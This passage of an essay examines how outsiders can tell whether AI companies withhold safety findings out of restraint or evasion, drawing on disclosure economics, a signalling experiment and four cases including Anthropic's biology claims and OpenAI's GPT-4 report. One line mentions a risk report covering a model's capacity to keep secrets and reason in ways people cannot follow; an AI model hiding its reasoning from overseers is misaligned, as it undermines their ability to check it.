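Outside checks make it harder for companies to use a false excuse for silence. Suppose there are 90 companies and 45 have an honest reason for silence. About 19 of the other 45 will hide their results. Now an inspector confirms the reasons of 40 honest companies and publishes their names. Only five honest companies remain among the 50 without a certificate, so q for that group is 10%, and the number hiding falls to about 11. This happens without the inspector catching anyone or reading any hidden results, because there are fewer honest companies left for the others to be mistaken for. Dye reached a similar conclusion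 about financial markets in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, where firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has any news.

### When the danger supplies the excuse

So far we have assumed that a company's honest reason for staying vague is unrelated to how dangerous its model is. That is unrealistic for biology, where a company has many more findings worth protecting if its model could help attackers.

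In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) treat every obstacle to speaking as a cost that only the company knows, and let that cost depend on what the company has to reveal. Revealing a trade secret might have a moderate cost, while being truly unable to speak counts as an infinite cost.

Suppose a company's chance of having an honest reason equals its danger, so a company at 0.9 has a 90% chance. Half of all companies still have an honest reason, as in the table's top row. But the threshold rises to about 0.68, only about 10% of the free companies hide, and about 9% of the silent companies are hiding something, down from 29%. The average danger of a silent company rises from 0.59 to 0.68.

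When a company has good reasons for staying silent, its silence reflects better on its honesty but also suggests that the danger is greater. A listener can believe that Anthropic has excellent reasons for not describing its biology findings and be more worried because of those reasons.

Bertomeu and colleagues also find that, when the costs of speaking are low or the facts are very uncertain, companies disclose less if outsiders are less sure of those costs. This is an argument for making companies label their redactions, so that readers know what sort of cost the company claims.

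Two of the assumptions fit AI companies badly. The theory assumes that a company can prove the facts in question, as it can with a test score, but nobody can prove that a leader sincerely thinks the risk is 10%. It also assumes that the company wants to look safe. A company selling a hacking tool to defenders may prefer to look alarmingly capable, so the results it withholds could be the disappointing ones.

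### People trust silence too much

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested the basic argument on 324 people. In each round, one player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing, but could not lie. Another player guessed the number. The sender earned more for a higher guess, and the guesser for a more accurate one. In theory, every sender with a 2 or more should reveal it, and guessers should take silence to mean a 1.

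About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 revealed it, but most of those with a 2 kept quiet. Their silence worked because guessers tended to guess too high when they heard nothing. Many people who knew to hide low numbers as senders didn't suspect others of doing the same when they were guessing. Over 45 rounds, guessers became suspicious enough only in a version where everyone learned the true number immediately after each round. Giving people overall figures on how often senders disclosed each number was not enough.

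Total suspicion was correct in the game because nobody there had an honest reason for silence. It would be unfair to an AI company, which may have one. But the public gets far less feedback than the players did. People seldom learn what a company left out of a safety report, and when they do, it is usually through a lawsuit or a leak.

Film studios sometimes exploit the same weakness, according to a study that Jin and colleagues cite. The studios keep poor films from critics until the release date, and audiences don't fully work out why there are no reviews.

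### What makes a test useful

An outsider needs evidence beyond the silence itself. A good test is one that companies with something to hide fail more often than companies with an honest reason for staying silent.

In the earlier example, about 45 of the silent companies had an honest reason and 19 did not. Suppose that 11 of those 19 also refuse to give their overall judgement of the risk, and that nine of the 45 honest companies refuse too, perhaps on a lawyer's advice. Of the 20 companies that refuse, 11 are hiding something. A refusal therefore raises the chance that a silent company is hiding something from about 30% to 55%, which is useful but far from proof. Failing several tests would be stronger evidence, though less so if the failures all have the same cause, such as the lawyer's advice.

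### Is only the method missing?

Fear of helping attackers can explain why a speaker leaves out how an attack would work. It doesn't explain why he also leaves out how worried he is, so outsiders can ask about that omission.

A leader may fail this test innocently because they have no considered judgement to share. Others may pass it with a statement that sounds like a judgement but reveals little, such as "I take this risk extremely seriously." Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand could say that as sincerely as someone who thinks it is one in three.

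### Are reassuring findings held back as strictly as alarming ones?

If a company publishes a score when its model does badly on a dangerous task, but withholds the score on the same task when the next model does well, concern about attackers is probably not the reason. Amodei accepts a version of this standard in a footnote to his essay, writing that the search for evidence must be honest enough that it "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger".

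The best protection is to decide in advance what to report. Navaie recommends that researchers name their main outcomes beforehand and publish failures and null results alongside successes. Readers can then notice if a promised number is missing.

Outsiders should compare a company's disclosures of good and bad results at the same level of detail, because the details of bad results can be more hazardous. Saying that a model failed at every stage of a dangerous task doesn't help an attacker, but saying that it succeeded at a particular stage might show an attacker where to begin. A company can therefore fairly name the stages when the model fails and withhold them when it succeeds. It is much harder to justify giving the overall score only when the model fails.

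Imbalance can run the other way too. A company that publishes every frightening result and mumbles about the dull ones may be advertising.

### Does anyone without a stake see the full version?

Showing the withheld pages to a critic is much riskier for a company than showing them only to its partners and customers, particularly if the critic can later say publicly that the published version is misleading.

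The reader still has to trust the company's choice of critic. Navaie proposes picking some claims by lottery for independent checking, so that a company can't steer the checkers towards its strongest work. He also wants researchers to disclose any access to models, data or computing power that an outsider trying to repeat the work would lack. Even a fully independent reader can judge only what the company wrote down or agreed to answer, as METR's experience with Anthropic's staff survey showed.

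### Is there a date, or a commitment that someone can check?

A company with an embarrassing secret has a reason not to promise to publish it by a certain day, because keeping the promise would expose it. If the company also publishes a cryptographic hash of the document when it makes the promise, outsiders can later check that nobody changed the document in the meantime.

The lack of a release date is weaker evidence of evasion when a company withholds biological information, because there is usually no fix to wait for. The company can still say what would make it reconsider, such as a new vaccine or another laboratory publishing the same information. Test scores and opinions don't present this difficulty, so a company that withholds them indefinitely needs to justify that more fully.

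Disclosure dates can also make evasion look like restraint if a company keeps postponing them, or if it reveals its impressive commitments on time and never reveals the weak ones.

### Do investors, lawmakers and staff hear the same story?

A company leader may give audiences different amounts of detail, but should give them all the same judgement. If a chief executive tells a conference that the danger is under control, tells investors that it could destroy the company and tells staff that nobody knows what to do about it, he has told at least two of those audiences something he doesn't believe.

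Outsiders can compare prospectuses, testimony, interviews and leaked memos, but they need to check the dates first, because an opinion from January may honestly have changed by September. They also need to allow for the stock wording of prospectuses and the motives of whoever leaked a memo.

### Does the conduct fit the danger?

A company can easily give a warning it doesn't believe, so it helps to look for expenses it would be unlikely to take on unless it did. Amodei describes one such expense at Anthropic, which runs classifiers, programs that detect and block answers related to biological weapons. On some models, they account for close to 5% of the total cost of running the model. He says this cuts into the company's margins, and worries that competitors could save money by removing theirs.

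That is decent evidence of sincerity, though a company might also think 5% worth paying for a good reputation or to avoid a catastrophic lawsuit. The figure is also Amodei's own.

Continuing to build AI is weaker evidence of insincerity than many critics assume. In the same essay, Amodei calls the idea of stopping the technology "fundamentally untenable", because if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast. Someone who believes that can be sincerely afraid of AI and still train the next model. The reasoning may be wrong and is certainly convenient for him, but it explains why he would keep building despite his fear. A company that hints at mass death while cutting its safety staff or skipping its own tests has no comparable explanation.

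### The tests on four cases

The four cases in this table cover most of the ways leaders or companies have been accused of saying too little. The verdicts are judgements, and some of the evidence is thin.

| Test | Amodei on biology, January 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GPT-4 report, March 2023 | Altman's plea to de-escalate, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is only the method missing? | Mostly. He gives a judgement and a result, but no baseline and no probability of attack | Mostly. Anthropic withheld flaws and the model, but published scores and its view of the danger | No. The gaps mainly concern how OpenAI built the model | Doesn't apply. He was not withholding a finding |
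| Are reassuring findings treated alike? | Mixed. He gives the best objection to his view, but no figure for how well safeguards work | Mostly. Anthropic reported failures, but projected too boldly from a small sample | Mostly. OpenAI published dangerous answers from early versions | Doubtful. He asked for calmer talk and made a glowing forecast |
| Does a body without a stake see it all? | Undecided. He doesn't identify the measurement | Partly. A government institute tested the model, but the firms that checked flaws work for Anthropic | Undecided. Outsiders tested the model, which is different from seeing how OpenAI built it | Doesn't apply |
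| Is there a date or commitment? | No, though there is no fix to wait for | Yes, for the flaws | No | Doesn't apply |
| Do all audiences hear the same story? | Mostly | Apparently | No. The chief scientist ranked the reasons and the report did not | Mixed |
| Does the conduct fit? | Mostly | Mostly | Fits guarding a product at least as well as preventing harm | Mixed |
| Verdict | Restraint, with a poorly documented number | Restraint about the flaws, undecided about the publicity | Mainly trade secrecy, half admitted | Undecided |

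Amodei's refusal to describe biological weapons looks like restraint because it is so narrow. He also told senators much the same thing in 2023 as he told readers in 2026, allowing for better models. His evidence for his reassurances is weaker. He says only that Anthropic has "generally found" its classifiers to be "highly robust", and he gives no failure rate.

For Mythos Preview, the deadline and the hashes count strongly in Anthropic's favour, as does the amount it published about the model's behaviour. On launch day it also released its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which includes sections an advertiser would not need, on the model's capacity to keep secrets and to reason in ways that people can't follow.

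Some evidence suggests that officials heard an account at least as serious as the public one. According to Platformer, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly questioned Amodei and other chief executives about the security of AI models before the announcement, and officials urged Wall Street banks to test Mythos Preview internally. The officials may have been responding to Anthropic's own account, so this is stronger evidence that Anthropic was consistent than that it was accurate.

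The case is weaker on the size of the claim, because the published record in November showed far fewer critical flaws than Carlini and colleagues had projected. Tom's Hardware objected to the tone in April, citing an analysis by the software company Red Hat that found many of the flaws were functional bugs that did not threaten security. Anthropic could have led with a more modest number without disclosing anything it had kept secret.

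The GPT-4 report does worst on these tests, though OpenAI did name competition in it as a reason for leaving details out. OpenAI didn't say which details it withheld for commercial reasons and which for safety, and Sutskever ranked the two reasons only in an interview. When a company gives a safety reason and a business reason in the same sentence, an outsider should ask how much of the missing information each one covers.

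The tests don't fit Altman's plea well because he was asking other people to speak differently. Fortune (2026) reported that in the same post he called for new policy to help with a difficult economic transition. He also said that technological progress would make the future "unbelievably good", a phrase that someone worried about exaggerated language might have toned down.

His company's lobbying raises a further doubt. He wrote in the post that the democratic process must remain more powerful than companies, and Platformer contrasted this with OpenAI's record. The company had opposed SB 1047, a California bill to set safety standards for the most advanced AI, and had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. It also backed an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability for serious harm, provided it published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm recklessly or intentionally.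 A person can sincerely fear AI and still think a particular bill is bad, so the lobbying doesn't prove that he wanted to keep the public quiet. But his call for democratic control would have been more convincing if he had named a law he supported.

He also kept talking about the danger himself. In September, within five months of the April post, he said that models were becoming superhuman in many of their abilities and "we are just sailing in unknown waters", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. A simpler reading of the post is that he was frightened and wanted people to stop throwing things, not that he was trying to hush up the danger.

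### Questions that need no dangerous answer

Refusing to give specifics is normal in business. Smith cites research on earnings calls, where managers sometimes refuse questions that ask for amounts of money, places or times. The researchers think managers do this to protect commercial secrets. An interviewer who asks an AI executive for something equally sensitive will learn very little from a refusal, so it is better to ask for things that an honest company could say publicly.

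- How likely is it that AI will contribute to an event that kills a million people by 2035, and what would change your estimate?
- In your latest test of whether the model helps beginners with biology, how many people took part, and how well did the group without the model do?
- How much of what you left out of this report would help an attacker, and how much would help a competitor?
- Have you ever withheld a reassuring result because it was too dangerous to publish?
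- Who outside the company has read the full version, and are they free to tell us if the public version is misleading?
- When will you next reconsider keeping this private, or what would have to happen first?
- Have you given your board, your investors or your staff a higher estimate of the danger than the one you just gave us?
- What test result would make you delay a product, and how close has any model come?

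A leader could answer all of these questions without naming a pathogen, an unpatched program or a step in an attack. Some answers might embarrass the company or create legal problems, but then it can give that as its reason for declining to answer.

The question about likelihood specifies an event and a date because answers to a vaguer question are hard to compare. Axios lists estimates of "p(doom)", the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, as high as 99.99%, from the researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Elon Musk has said about 20%. Some people use the term to mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, so two people who give the same number may expect different futures.

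Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess". An executive who agrees can say so and still give a range, as Hinton did. "I don't know, but I'd be surprised if it were below 5%" is a useful answer, and a listener can compare it with what the same person says next year.

Legislators can go further than interviewers because they can question a witness in a closed session. They can then ask the witness, yes or no, whether the public answer would leave a voter with the same impression as the private one.

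If a leader still declines to answer on security grounds, an outsider can ask what an attacker could do with the answer. An attacker who knew the location of an unpatched flaw could exploit it, but it is hard to imagine how one could use the number of people in a control group.
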